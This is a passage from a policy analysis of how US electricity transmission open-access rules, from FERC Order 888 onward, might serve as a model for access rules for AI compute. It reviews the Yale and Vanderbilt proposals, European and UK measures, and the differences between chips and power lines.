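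FERC set minimum standards for these bodies. Among other things, each must be independent of companies that trade power, cover a large enough region, administer the tariff, calculate and post spare capacity, and plan new lines. FERC had already insisted on independence when it rejected the first governance plans for the New England and New York operators because they gave too many advisory committee votes to utilities that owned both plants and lines.

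Joining a regional operator was voluntary. Most utilities with interstate lines had to file a plan for one by October 2000, or explain what they had done towards one and what obstacles they faced. Several customers wanted membership to be compulsory, but FERC expected persuasion to be quicker and to produce operators that suited their regions.

Most of the resulting operators also run a power market. In these markets, a generator offers power at a price and no longer has to reserve a path with the owner of the lines. The operator uses the cheapest combination of plants whose output the lines can carry. If a line is full, prices differ between its two ends.

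Even when the operator is fair, a generator can take advantage of a shortage, for example by holding back one plant to raise the price its others earn. FERC therefore required operators to have their markets monitored, either by an outside firm or by an internal unit. The monitor compares companies' offers with their estimated costs, investigates suspicious plant outages and publishes its findings. It cannot impose fines, but it refers possible violations to FERC. Unlike a customer who complains, it sees confidential data from every participant and has no deal of its own at stake.

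Regional operators formed in much of the country, but not in the Southeast, the Northwest or much of the Southwest. In 2002 FERC proposed a Standard Market Design that would have required independent operation everywhere. The proposal failed, which Power Magazine attributes to opposition from integrated utilities, states' fears of losing authority, and the proposal's complexity. Some utilities outside the regional operators agreed to smaller steps. Two in Arizona accepted independent market monitors, and Entergy got approval for an outside coordinator of its transmission service.

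### How a line can look full

Utilities that kept control of their lines also kept control of an important calculation. Available transfer capability is the amount of power that a utility can still offer to carry between two points. FERC set out the formula in a notice that appeared in the Federal Register as *Information Requirements for Available Transfer Capability* (2005):

*available transfer capability = total transfer capability − existing commitments − transmission reserve margin − capacity benefit margin*

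Total transfer capability is how much power the system can reliably move between the two points. Existing commitments include service already sold and capacity set aside for native load. The transmission reserve margin allows for uncertainty about grid conditions. The capacity benefit margin is set aside so that companies supplying local customers can import backup power from neighbouring systems. The largest of those companies is often the utility itself.

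Suppose an independent generator wants to send 100 MW over a route that can carry 1,000 MW. The table shows two calculations the utility might make on the same day.

| | Smaller margins (MW) | Larger margins (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Total transfer capability | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Existing commitments | −700 | −700 |
| Transmission reserve margin | −50 | −120 |
| Capacity benefit margin | −100 | −180 |
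| **Available transfer capability** | **150** | **0** |

With the smaller margins, the generator gets its 100 MW and 50 MW are left over. With the larger margins, the line has no room for the generator, although the line's physical capacity and existing commitments are the same. An engineer might defend either set of margins, because how much capacity to hold back in case something goes wrong is a matter of judgement. Favouritism is therefore hard to distinguish from honest caution, which makes it hard to prove.

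A utility can get the same result by inflating its existing commitments. In a case Aquila Power brought against Entergy, FERC found in 2000 that Entergy had reserved capacity for native load without designating the power sources it would use, a designation the tariff required. The improper reservation lowered the capability Entergy posted.

In July 1999 the city of Clarksdale, Mississippi, tried to buy 20 MW of power that would be delivered over Entergy's lines. Entergy refused because it calculated the available capability as zero. Clarksdale complained, and the next day the posted figure was 1,700 MW, but the seller had already found another buyer. Clarksdale's account, the source for these events, does not establish whether the zero figure was a mistake or deliberate.

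Before 2007, utilities had no standard method for calculating available transmission capability. Some calculated total capability first and subtracted from it, while others started with available capability and worked back to the total. Only some used a capacity benefit margin. The inconsistency could also be dangerous, because a utility that overstated its available capability might overload a line. Before the blackout of August 2003, operators were calculating available capability from forecasts about seven days ahead, and FERC thought this lag had contributed to the blackout.

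### Order 890 and the limits of discretion

FERC adopted Order 890 in February 2007 to reduce this kind of discretion. Utilities had to choose one of three approved methods for calculating available transfer capability (FERC, 2007) and publish how they applied it. NERC, the national reliability body, would work out the details with the industry. Modern calculations can be more complex than the basic formula. For example, the calculation in *ATC Flowchart*, from BPA, the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's grid, adds back capacity that customers have released and allows for power flowing in the opposite direction.

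One of the complaints behind Order 2000 had involved opposite flows. A group of Ohio municipal utilities could not get power across the boundary between AEP and FirstEnergy because both companies were reporting zero capability, so it had to buy from FirstEnergy at $4,000 per megawatt-hour. The group could not see how the connection could be full in both directions, since the two flows should partly cancel out.

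FERC's *Commission Adopts Order No. 890* (2007) describes several other changes. Utilities had to open their planning of new lines to customers and post all their business rules for transmission service. Previously, a utility could refuse a long-term request, such as one for five years, because the line would be full for a single hour. Now it had to consider offering "conditional firm" service, which meant firm service for the hours when the line had room.

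Two utilities, E.ON and Southern, objected that FERC had again failed to show any actual discrimination. Southern also argued that a utility earns more by granting requests than by refusing them. In *Preventing Undue Discrimination and Preference in Transmission Service* (2007), FERC answered the first objection by citing the court rulings that had upheld Order 888. It accepted Southern's point for some point-to-point sales. But network customers pay according to their share of total demand, so a utility usually earns no extra transmission revenue by letting one of them connect another power source, and it may lose a sale.

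Some months after its parent settled the case about network service, South Carolina Electric & Gas asked FERC to give native load more protection when utilities have to cut deliveries. FERC left native load's priority unchanged. It also kept functional unbundling, so Order 890 tightened the original rule without changing who controlled the lines.

Moot had argued for this kind of reform two years earlier. He thought many disputes were about what the rules meant when a line was full, and that heavier penalties would not help if nobody knew what the rules required. He noted that some regional operators had run into the same uncertainties with FERC's tariff, even though they had no plants to favour. That is good evidence that unclear rules caused part of the trouble, but it does not rule out favouritism by utilities with their own plants, which had a reason to exploit unclear rules.

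### The dispute moves to connections and planning

A power plant can't use its right to the grid unless it can connect. Order 888 barely covered new connections, so each developer had to negotiate with the local utility. In 2003, FERC issued Order 2003, which set standard procedures and a standard contract for connecting plants larger than 20 MW. FERC again reasoned that many of the decisions involved were "subjective" and that a utility with its own plants could exploit that.

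Under the standard procedures, utilities put projects in a queue and studied them in order of application. Applying was cheap, so developers often entered several possible sites and dropped most of them later. When a project dropped out, the utility had to redo its studies, and the cost of the grid upgrades the project would have paid for could fall on the projects behind it, some of which then dropped out as well.

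Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage in the queues at the end of 2024, far more than the capacity of all the power plants then operating in the United States. Most of it will never be built. Only about 13 percent of the capacity in applications filed between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

FERC responded in 2023 with Order 2023. Grid companies now study projects in groups and divide the upgrade costs among the projects in each group. Developers must put down larger deposits and show that they control the land, an approach known as "first-ready, first-served". Grid companies previously only had to make reasonable efforts to finish a study on time, but the order set fixed deadlines and penalties for missing them. New software may also help. Levine reports that the Midwestern grid operator has cut one kind of connection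 study from two years to ten days.

A neutral queue can be slow for everyone, so these delays are not in themselves discrimination, but they create pressure to favour some projects. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, got FERC's permission to move 51 projects, mostly gas plants, ahead of others to meet rising demand. Some FERC commissioners defended this as a one-time emergency measure, while others thought it compromised open access. This differs from the problem Order 888 addressed, because the favoured projects did not have to belong to the owner of the lines. A regulator that expects a shortage may itself want some customers to go first.

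A utility can also use planning to protect its plants for decades, by not building the line that would let in cheaper power. Order 890 made planning more open. Order 1000, issued in 2011, required utilities to take part in regional plans and agree on how to divide the cost of new lines among those who benefit. It also removed the local utility's right of first refusal over regionally funded lines from federal tariffs, but several states then passed laws giving their utilities that right back.

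### What economists have measured

FERC had forecast in 1996 that open access would save billions of dollars a year. Nobody can check this simply by comparing electricity costs before and after, because three changes overlapped:

- **Open access** gave competing generators a right to use the lines. It applied across the country from 1996.
- **Organised markets** let a regional grid operator decide which plants run, based on their offers. They spread one region at a time.
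- **State restructuring** opened retail sales to competition and often led utilities to sell their plants. About half the states tried some version of it, and some later reversed course.

Order 888 applied to almost all investor-owned utilities at once, so there is no good comparison group of unaffected utilities. The best studies therefore compare states or regions that changed at different times, and mainly measure the effects of organised markets and state restructuring.

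New competitors entered the market, which is the most direct sign that open access worked. Moot cites an industry estimate that independent generators added about 160,000 MW between 1997 and 2004, though this probably includes plants they bought from utilities. The growth extended to regions that had no grid operator at the time. Entergy's area ended up with one of the largest surpluses of generating capacity in the country. But cheap gas turbines, state laws and the Energy Policy Act of 1992 also encouraged new plants, and a surplus of plants does not prove that their owners could deliver their power.

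*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) used data from 1981 to 1999 to compare the operating efficiency of existing fossil-fuel plants in three groups: investor-owned plants in states that restructured, investor-owned plants in other states, and publicly owned plants, which the reforms hardly affected. Efficiency improved most at the investor-owned plants in restructuring states and least at the publicly owned plants. A 2004 working-paper version, summarised in Giberson's *Benefits Of Restructuring The Electric Industry In The Us*, put the reduction in labour and other non-fuel costs at about 5 percent. Most of the new markets had barely started by 1999, so managers seem to have cut costs because they expected competition. Open access may have made the prospect of competition believable, but it applied in both groups of states, so it cannot explain the difference between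 them.

The effect on nuclear plants was larger. Davis and Wolfram (2012) studied US reactors during a period when utilities sold almost half of them to independent companies. Deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent increase in output from the same reactors, mainly because they spent less time shut down. Davis and Wolfram valued the increase at about $2.5 billion a year. Many of the buyers specialised in running reactors, so some of the improvement may have come from their experience rather than from competition.

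Mansur and White come closest to separating the effects of organised markets from those of open access. They studied the entry of several Midwestern utilities into PJM in October 2004. Generators there already had a right to use the lines, but they had to find buyers and arrange each sale separately. After the change, PJM's auction matched plants and demand across the whole area. Power flows from the Midwest to the East rose quickly, and they estimated the gain at about $160 million a year, much more than the change had cost. No major new line explains the increase. After eight years of open access, many profitable trades were therefore still not being made because traders could not find or arrange them.

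Cicala (2022) found something similar on a national scale. He used hourly data from 1999 to 2012 to compare areas that had adopted market-based dispatch with areas that had not yet done so. Markets reduced the cost of generating power by about 5 percent. Areas traded about 25 percent more electricity with each other and ran expensive plants less often when cheaper ones were available.

MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, used detailed records of electricity sales and found that generators raised their markups by more than their modest efficiency gains lowered costs, so consumers paid more. For example, if a plant's cost fell from $40 to $38 per megawatt-hour but its markup rose from $3 to $8, its price would rise from $43 to $46. They attribute the higher prices mainly to market power among wholesale sellers and call for careful market design and monitoring.

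Their result is contested. *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, relays a point by the economist Jim Bushnell about simple price comparisons between states. California's prices are high for many reasons, and without California, price increases in restructured states are similar to those elsewhere. This weakens such comparisons, but it does not directly answer a study based on individual sales.

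Borenstein and Bushnell (2015) reviewed two decades of restructuring and concluded that it had made generation significantly more efficient, but that other forces, especially the price of natural gas, had affected customers' bills more. Gas plants often set the market price, so bills in restructured states were more sensitive to changes in gas prices. Borenstein and Bushnell also argue that much of the political support for reform came from people who hoped to avoid paying for expensive old plants, which shifts costs without reducing them.

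The studies give good evidence that organised markets cut production costs by a few percent, but much weaker evidence that consumers received the savings. No one has measured the separate effect of Order 888. The order was probably necessary for many of the other changes, because an independent company would be unlikely to buy a power plant if the local utility could refuse to carry its electricity.

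### The California crisis

California opened its market in 1998 and went much further than Order 888 required. An independent operator took over the lines, and the three big utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants. The state made the utilities buy and sell through a new power exchange, where prices changed every hour, and discouraged them from signing long-term contracts. Meanwhile, the state froze most retail prices.

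In 2000, dry weather reduced hydroelectric output while demand and gas prices rose. Wholesale spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion a year later. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) estimated what prices would have been if no seller had been able to influence them, and attributed 59 percent of the increase in spending to market power. The utilities had to buy at these prices and resell for much less. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after several rounds of rolling blackouts in the state.

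The crisis is poor evidence against open access to transmission. The sellers who profited most were not utilities shutting rivals out of their lines, and other regions with open access did not collapse. The crisis does show that equal access cannot keep prices down when supply is short and a few sellers know that all their plants are needed to meet demand. Traders at Enron and elsewhere also made money by exploiting the rules for managing congested lines, including by scheduling power they never meant to deliver.

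FERC later conceded in a white paper on market design that Order 2000 had included no measures against market power and could not prevent badly designed markets. The crisis also made other states wary of handing over control of their grids. Moot names fear of similar failures as one reason why the Southeast, the Northwest and the Southwest avoided regional operators. In those regions, FERC still had to rely largely on functional unbundling, a remedy it had already judged inadequate.

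## What access rules for compute have been proposed or adopted?

Most American proposals for access to compute would need a new statute, because their supporters do not expect courts to order access under existing antitrust law. European governments have concentrated on helping customers leave a cloud provider rather than on requiring providers to accept customers.

### Why supporters do not rely on antitrust law

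A startup that could not rent chips might sue under the essential facilities doctrine. The usual test comes from the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). MCI, then a young long-distance telephone company, needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. According to the technology policy blog Project DISCO, which quotes the ruling, a plaintiff must show four things:

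1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The startup might fail at the first step because Amazon, the largest provider, has 26 percent of the cloud market, far short of a monopoly, although a court might define a narrower market for large AI clusters. The second step is also hard. MCI won its claim over the local networks but lost when it demanded connections to AT&T's long-distance circuits. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that MCI built such circuits itself. A cloud provider could make the same argument against any developer that is building its own data centres.

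The case also took a long time. AT&T refused the local connections in 1973 and 1974, and internal documents suggested "buying time" through "delaying tactics". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator, ordered AT&T to connect MCI in 1974. The appeals court ruled on the antitrust claims nine years later.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since made such claims harder to win. Its 2004 decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (*Trinko*) concerned Verizon's duty under the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to share its local network. Competitors complained in late 1999 that Verizon was leaving many of their orders unfilled, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

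Besides the effect on investment, the Court worried that judges would have to set prices and quantities, which it thought they do badly, and that forced negotiations might help competitors collude. The concern about judges is a reason to prefer a regulator. FERC, for example, routinely reviews transmission rates.

*Trinko* leaves compute customers one argument, based on how the Court distinguished Verizon from Otter Tail, the utility that had refused to carry power for towns. Otter Tail already sold transmission to other customers, whereas Verizon had never offered the disputed parts of its network to the public. Cloud providers rent chips to the public, so a startup that one of them turned away could argue that its case resembles *Otter Tail*. The argument would be weaker if the startup wanted a cluster that the provider had built only for its own researchers.

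The decision also suggests that an access law for compute might make it harder for customers to win access through antitrust suits, leaving them to depend on whatever remedies the new law gave them. The 1996 Act expressly preserved antitrust law, but the U.S. Supreme Court read that clause as keeping existing claims without adding new ones. It also held that courts have no need to force access where a regulator can already do so.

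The Court addressed pricing in *linkLine*, a 2009 case about AT&T's wholesale charges. Suppose a cloud provider charges a rival $10 for the compute behind a batch of chatbot answers and sells the same batch from its own chatbot for $11. The rival has $2 of other costs, so it loses $1 on every batch. *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Antitrust Price-Squeeze Claims* (2009), a client memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains why the rival would probably lose an antitrust suit. Unless antitrust law already obliges the provider to deal with it, the rival must show that the $11 price is below the provider's cost and that the provider could later recoup the loss, so the claim fails if the batch costs the provider $8.

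All nine justices agreed on the outcome in *linkLine*, but four thought the majority had decided more than it needed to. Under the ruling, antitrust law itself can still create a duty to deal in some cases. The main example is a 1985 case from Aspen, in which the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full retail price. A cloud provider that dropped a paying developer and refused the developer's offer to pay full list price would come closer to this exception than one that had never served the developer. In *Trinko*, however, the Court placed the Aspen case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

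Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that an agency should write the rules in advance, because it can consult more people than a court can, set different rules for different situations, and change them as the technology changes. They accept that such rules can do harm, for instance by creating new barriers to entry, and defend them only where the expected benefits outweigh that harm.

### The Yale proposal, from chips to applications

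Narechania and Sitaraman's article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* applies this approach to each layer of AI production, starting with chips. While chips are scarce, designers and manufacturers would have to serve customers equally. The government could also use subsidies to create more suppliers. The Chips and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes, and they want officials to consider competition when awarding such money. They note that the Commerce Department wanted at least two large clusters of chip factories but did not commit to having different companies run them.

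Under Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal, the cloud would face the most rules. Cloud companies would have to give up their models and applications, serve any customer and publish uniform prices, which a regulator might also set. Narechania and Sitaraman describe non-discrimination without this separation as possibly "second-best". They would also make different clouds work together more easily, so that a developer could train a model on one and run it on another.

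For models, they suggest equal access to commercially available training data and to the models themselves. A small company building a legal assistant on one of OpenAI's models could then demand the same terms that OpenAI gives its own applications. They also raise a more intrusive possibility, **federated learning**, in which several companies train a shared model while each keeps its data on its own machines. If the law required this, every participant would benefit from improvements based on the others' users. The Court's worry about investment seems strongest here, because a company would have less reason to pay for improvements that its competitors receive automatically.

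The article proposes no separate access rule for applications, where many companies already compete. It argues that access rules are still needed when models are free to download, because the people who train and run those models need chips and usually a cloud provider.

Narechania and Sitaraman offer lawmakers a set of tools, and leave most of the detail to them.

### The Vanderbilt model bill

Ramzanali's September 2025 blueprint for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, is more detailed and includes the full text of a sample federal bill for the cloud layer. He adapted much of the bill from digital platform bills that members of Congress proposed from 2021 onwards, none of which became law.

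The bill covers any company that rents out basic computing infrastructure or the platforms on which customers build software, and any company that owns or controls such a provider. It sets no minimum size, so an AI developer that began renting out its spare chips would come under the same rules as Amazon. Ramzanali defends this by arguing that small businesses hardly take part in this market and that new entrants should meet the same standards.

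**Section 101** requires structural separation within a year. A cloud provider could not own a business that develops or sells AI models, AI applications or software delivered online, so Microsoft would have to separate its cloud business from its AI products and the online version of Office. The ban also covers any "beneficial interest", which the bill defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. This would probably include some minority investments in AI developers. The separated companies could not share directors or staff.

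The wording may be broader than Ramzanali intends, because it also covers a business that merely "utilizes" an AI model. There is an exception for AI that a provider uses only to improve its own operations, but it is unclear whether Amazon's online shop, which uses AI throughout, would qualify.

Ramzanali does not think separation would necessarily hurt shareholders. They would exchange part of one company for shares in another, and an independent Amazon Web Services might attract customers who now avoid buying from a competitor. This is plausible, but he relies mainly on commentators, investors and former executives to support it.

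**Section 102** forbids a provider from discriminating among "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service. This applies to the provider's own businesses, companies it has invested in and companies it has partnered with. The coverage of partners matters because a close partnership could survive the separation of ownership. The section also bans specific practices, including:

- volume discounts, among them discounts for promising to spend a certain amount;
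- cloud credits, free trials and similar offers to new customers;
- bundles that combine cloud services with unrelated products;
- priority for affiliated companies when capacity is scarce;
- "egress fees", which providers charge customers for moving their data out.

The bill's pricing rule is stricter than electricity law. If a customer who rents 100,000 chips costs 10 percent less per chip to serve than one who rents 10,000, a regulator applying electricity law's undue discrimination test could allow a 10 percent discount, while Section 102 would ban it. The ban would end the kind of favourable deal that FTC staff found between cloud providers and their AI partners, but it would also end the free credits that many startups begin with.

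In other ways the bill is weaker than Order 888. The blueprint describes the two usual parts of a neutrality rule as a duty to "serve all comers" and non-discrimination, but the bill contains only the second. A provider could refuse everyone who wanted 10,000 chips for three months, as long as it treated its own researchers the same way. It would have no duty to build more capacity, and no regulator would approve its rates. The bill also does not set an order of service for a shortage. It stops affiliates from being served first, but a large unaffiliated company might still be served before a startup if a court decided that the two were not similarly situated.

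Providers would have to publish all their prices and discounts, along with their policies on quality, priority and refusing service. A startup could then compare its own quote with the public price. But the bill does not require anything like OASIS, the utilities' public record of spare capacity and requests. The ban on priority for affiliates would outlaw the queue-jumping that FTC staff described, but without such a record, a startup that lost its place might never find out.

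**Section 103**, on switching, would require providers to transfer customers' data without charge and make common products work with those of other clouds. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would decide at least once a year which products this covers.

The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the bill, as could anyone injured by a violation. A startup that proved $4 million in losses would recover three times that amount, plus its legal costs. These private suits matter more because, under *Trinko*, a customer might not be able to rely on antitrust law.

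This design provides only part of what supporters want from rules set in advance. Congress would ban certain practices beforehand, but courts would still enforce the bans after the fact and have to decide which customers are similarly situated. FERC settled many such questions in the tariff, before any customer applied.

The rest of the bill deals with national security. One provision requires the Commerce Department to finish a rule on verifying foreign customers, but without the reports on large training runs that the department had proposed.

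The bill excludes companies that use only their own computers. Ramzanali supports this exclusion because companies of all sizes run their own machines and he does not think this distorts the market. He acknowledges that a developer such as Meta, which builds its own AI data centres, could therefore stay vertically integrated. Google could apparently also comply by no longer renting out its chips and keeping them all for Gemini, which would leave other developers with less compute to rent. Order 888 does not let utilities avoid its access rules in the same way, by reserving their lines for themselves.

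Ramzanali cites similar ideas from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Both have discussed separation, neutrality and easier switching for the cloud. The main difference is that they published policy reports, while he drafted a bill.

### Switching rules and investigations in Europe

None of the main measures in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom copies Order 888. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has the most detailed rules for cloud customers, but they cover leaving a provider. A customer can be required to give at most two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. It may charge the customer what the switch costs it until January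 12, 2027, and nothing after that date. A provider of basic infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service.

The Data Act does not require the new provider to accept the customer. If a startup wants to move a 10,000-chip training run to Google, Google can say it has no room and refuse without violating the Act. The table compares the Act with Order 888 and the Vanderbilt bill.

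| | Order 888 | Vanderbilt model bill | EU Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve eligible customers | Yes | No | No |
| Same terms as the owner's own business | Yes, for wholesale power | Yes | No |
| Duty to expand when capacity is short | Yes | No | No |
| Public record of spare capacity | Yes | No | No |
| Right to switch provider without a fee | No | Yes | From January 2027 |

France has also regulated one of the practices that Ramzanali would ban. A 2024 law limits how long cloud credits can last and stops providers from making them conditional on exclusivity.

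The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses need to reach their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as gatekeepers even though they do not meet the Act's numerical thresholds. It aimed to finish in about a year. It also opened a separate investigation into whether the Act's duties suit the cloud.

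Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them, and it must let users switch. But the Act's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks. Gatekeeper status alone would therefore not give an AI developer a right to rent chips on the terms that Microsoft gives itself.

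British law comes closer. An inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year and criticised egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's software licences. It did not object to discounts for committed spending, which the Vanderbilt bill would ban. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" under a 2024 law.

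Once a company has that status, the CMA can order it to trade on fair and reasonable terms and forbid it to discriminate among users or favour its own products. The CMA could use these powers to write an open access rule for compute without new legislation, but the inquiry's concerns were mostly about switching and software licences.

The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is instead meant to increase supply. When the Commission announced it in April 2025, the main goal was to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. More capacity could make access easier for everyone, but it would not oblige data centre owners to treat competitors fairly.

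### Putting American chip buyers first

The GAIN AI Act of 2025, proposed in the US Congress, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries, and to certify that they had no backlog of American orders. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

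This is a priority rule that deliberately treats customers unequally based on their location. It doesn't rank American buyers, so if Amazon and a startup both wanted the same chips, the seller could still choose Amazon. Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia, which would have lost sales abroad, opposed it.

The Vanderbilt bill would designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure. Ramzanali says this would let the government use the Defense Production Act to allocate cloud capacity for defence. If it did, other customers would have to wait, regardless of the published terms.

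### Public compute

A government can also supply compute itself. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a **public option**, a public service that competes with private ones. It would give researchers and small developers an alternative to private providers, and might lower private prices somewhat. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a cooperative research cloud owned jointly by universities, nonprofits and the government. Because its users would own it, it would have little reason to overcharge them.

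The best-known American scheme is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024. Narechania and Sitaraman worried that the plans allowed the government to buy compute from commercial clouds, which would still benefit researchers but would give public money to the companies whose power the scheme was supposed to reduce. The pilot has relied partly on contributions from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. California passed a law in September 2025 to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, with a report due by January 2027.

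Public programmes usually ration compute through applications, so researchers can request time on a machine but have no right to it. These programmes are also small by the standards of frontier training. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, a little over half of what the startup in the earlier example wanted to rent. The EU plans much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, so each would have enough for ten such startups at once.

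## Would the transmission rules work for compute?

FERC designed Order 888 for transmission lines, which last for decades and which rivals cannot sensibly duplicate. AI compute is different enough that some of the order's rules would still work, but others would be useless or harmful.

### Rivals can build data centres

FERC's case for an industry-wide rule depended on utilities owning "monopoly transmission facilities".

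No company has that kind of control over compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership is becoming more concentrated, but these five companies are building the same kind of facility in competition with each other. Others have joined them, including SpaceX, which built data centres for its own models and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

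A startup cannot do what SpaceX did. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. But a startup can approach several sellers, while the independent generator had to deal with whoever owned the local lines. A ban on self-preferencing would still make sense for compute, but a duty to serve needs more evidence because one refusal does not shut the startup out of the market. A regulator might find that evidence in a narrower market, such as clusters of more than 10,000 connected chips, which only a few providers may offer.

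Narechania and Sitaraman think AI's basic industrial structure is already stable enough to regulate, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. SpaceX's arrival is some evidence that the structure is less stable than they think, although very few companies could afford to follow it.

### Chips are less uniform than megawatts

FERC could describe most of what transmission customers needed with two standard services, because megawatts are interchangeable. Chips vary much more. Epoch AI found that Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, mainly in chips it designs itself. Software written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work before it runs well on Google's. Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", based on the peak speed of a common Nvidia chip, but warns that a chip's usefulness depends on the job.

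A compute tariff could still define some standard products, such as an hour on one server or a month on 1,000 chips of a named type with a stated network speed. In Order 888-A, FERC required utilities to offer any transmission service they were "reasonably capable of providing", even if they did not yet provide it to anyone. Customers who wanted something customised had to negotiate for it or use the slow procedure from 1992. That division would work well for ordinary rentals but poorly for frontier training runs. Most of those runs need something customised, so the developers who compete most directly with the provider would end up in the slow procedure.

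### Shortages start with chips and contracts

A transmission line fills up because of physical limits on a particular route, whereas compute runs short when demand grows faster than factories can make chips and builders can connect data centres to power. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three of the largest clouds were short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

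Providers have also already sold much of their future capacity. A company's backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. Scott (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, puts Microsoft's at $677 billion, up 73 percent in a year. Oracle's was $664 billion in September (Moadel 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*). CoreWeave, a much smaller specialist provider, had $132.5 billion at the end of that month (Sean 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). These totals are only a rough guide to AI compute, because Microsoft's includes ordinary business software and the same chips may be counted twice when one cloud company rents from another.

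The duty to expand would work poorly for compute. When a utility builds a line for a customer, the grid can carry more power. If a law made Microsoft buy chips for a startup while chip factories were already at full output, Microsoft would take chips that another provider's customers would have used. FERC's tariff limits the duty to facilities the utility has the right to expand. A similar limit for compute could confine the duty to the parts of a data centre that a provider controls, such as buildings and cooling.

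Existing customers' right to renew would also do harm in the cloud, because it would mostly help today's largest developers keep the scarcest clusters.

### Hardware that ages in years

Under the 1996 tariff, the full series of studies could take 240 days. That is less than 2 percent of the life of a 40-year line, but 13 percent of the life of a chip that its owner replaces after five years.

Chips also lose value while they still work. Epoch AI's figures imply that each megawatt of OpenAI's data centres supported roughly 500 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and roughly 900 two years later. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. A company that owned 3 percent of the stock in January and bought nothing would have owned about 1 percent by December.

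Rules requiring equal terms and published prices can work at this pace, but FERC's timetables are too slow. If a customer could postpone service for up to five years, as the tariff allows, the chips might be obsolete before the customer used them.

### Nobody outside can see what is spare

FERC noted in 2006 that a utility could lower its posted spare capacity by using its "judgment" to reduce a line's rating or treat equipment as out of service.

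Outsiders know even less about compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1 million to 2.5 million. The range is wide because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products, which an access regulator would need to know.

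Company records would help, but they also need interpreting. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows each developer's own accounting for such arrangements, and this choice may change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent. A regulator would have to define who is "using" a chip before it could decide whether a provider favoured itself.

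FERC's rules on posting capacity and keeping records are worth copying, but a compute regulator would also need auditors with access to the provider's scheduling logs.

### Owners that serve only themselves

The Vanderbilt bill exempts companies that use only their own computers, so a cloud provider could escape the bill's duties if it stopped renting out chips.

Antitrust law might not stop it either. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson considers a dominant provider that cuts off competing AI developers and gives the chips to its own AI division. Slawson thinks a court would treat this as ordinary competition if the division's models improved substantially as a result.

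Suppose a provider makes a profit of 50 cents per chip-hour on 60,000 rented chips, or about $263 million a year. If it expects equal access to cost its own AI business more than that each year, it gains by letting the rental contracts expire and keeping the chips for itself.

The largest providers are unlikely to withdraw completely. Cloud services bring in 66 percent of Amazon's profits, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and GSFM's *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 82 percent in a year. These providers would have more reason to withdraw partially. If the rule covered only the chips a provider offered for rent, the provider could keep its newest clusters for its own use and rent out the old ones.

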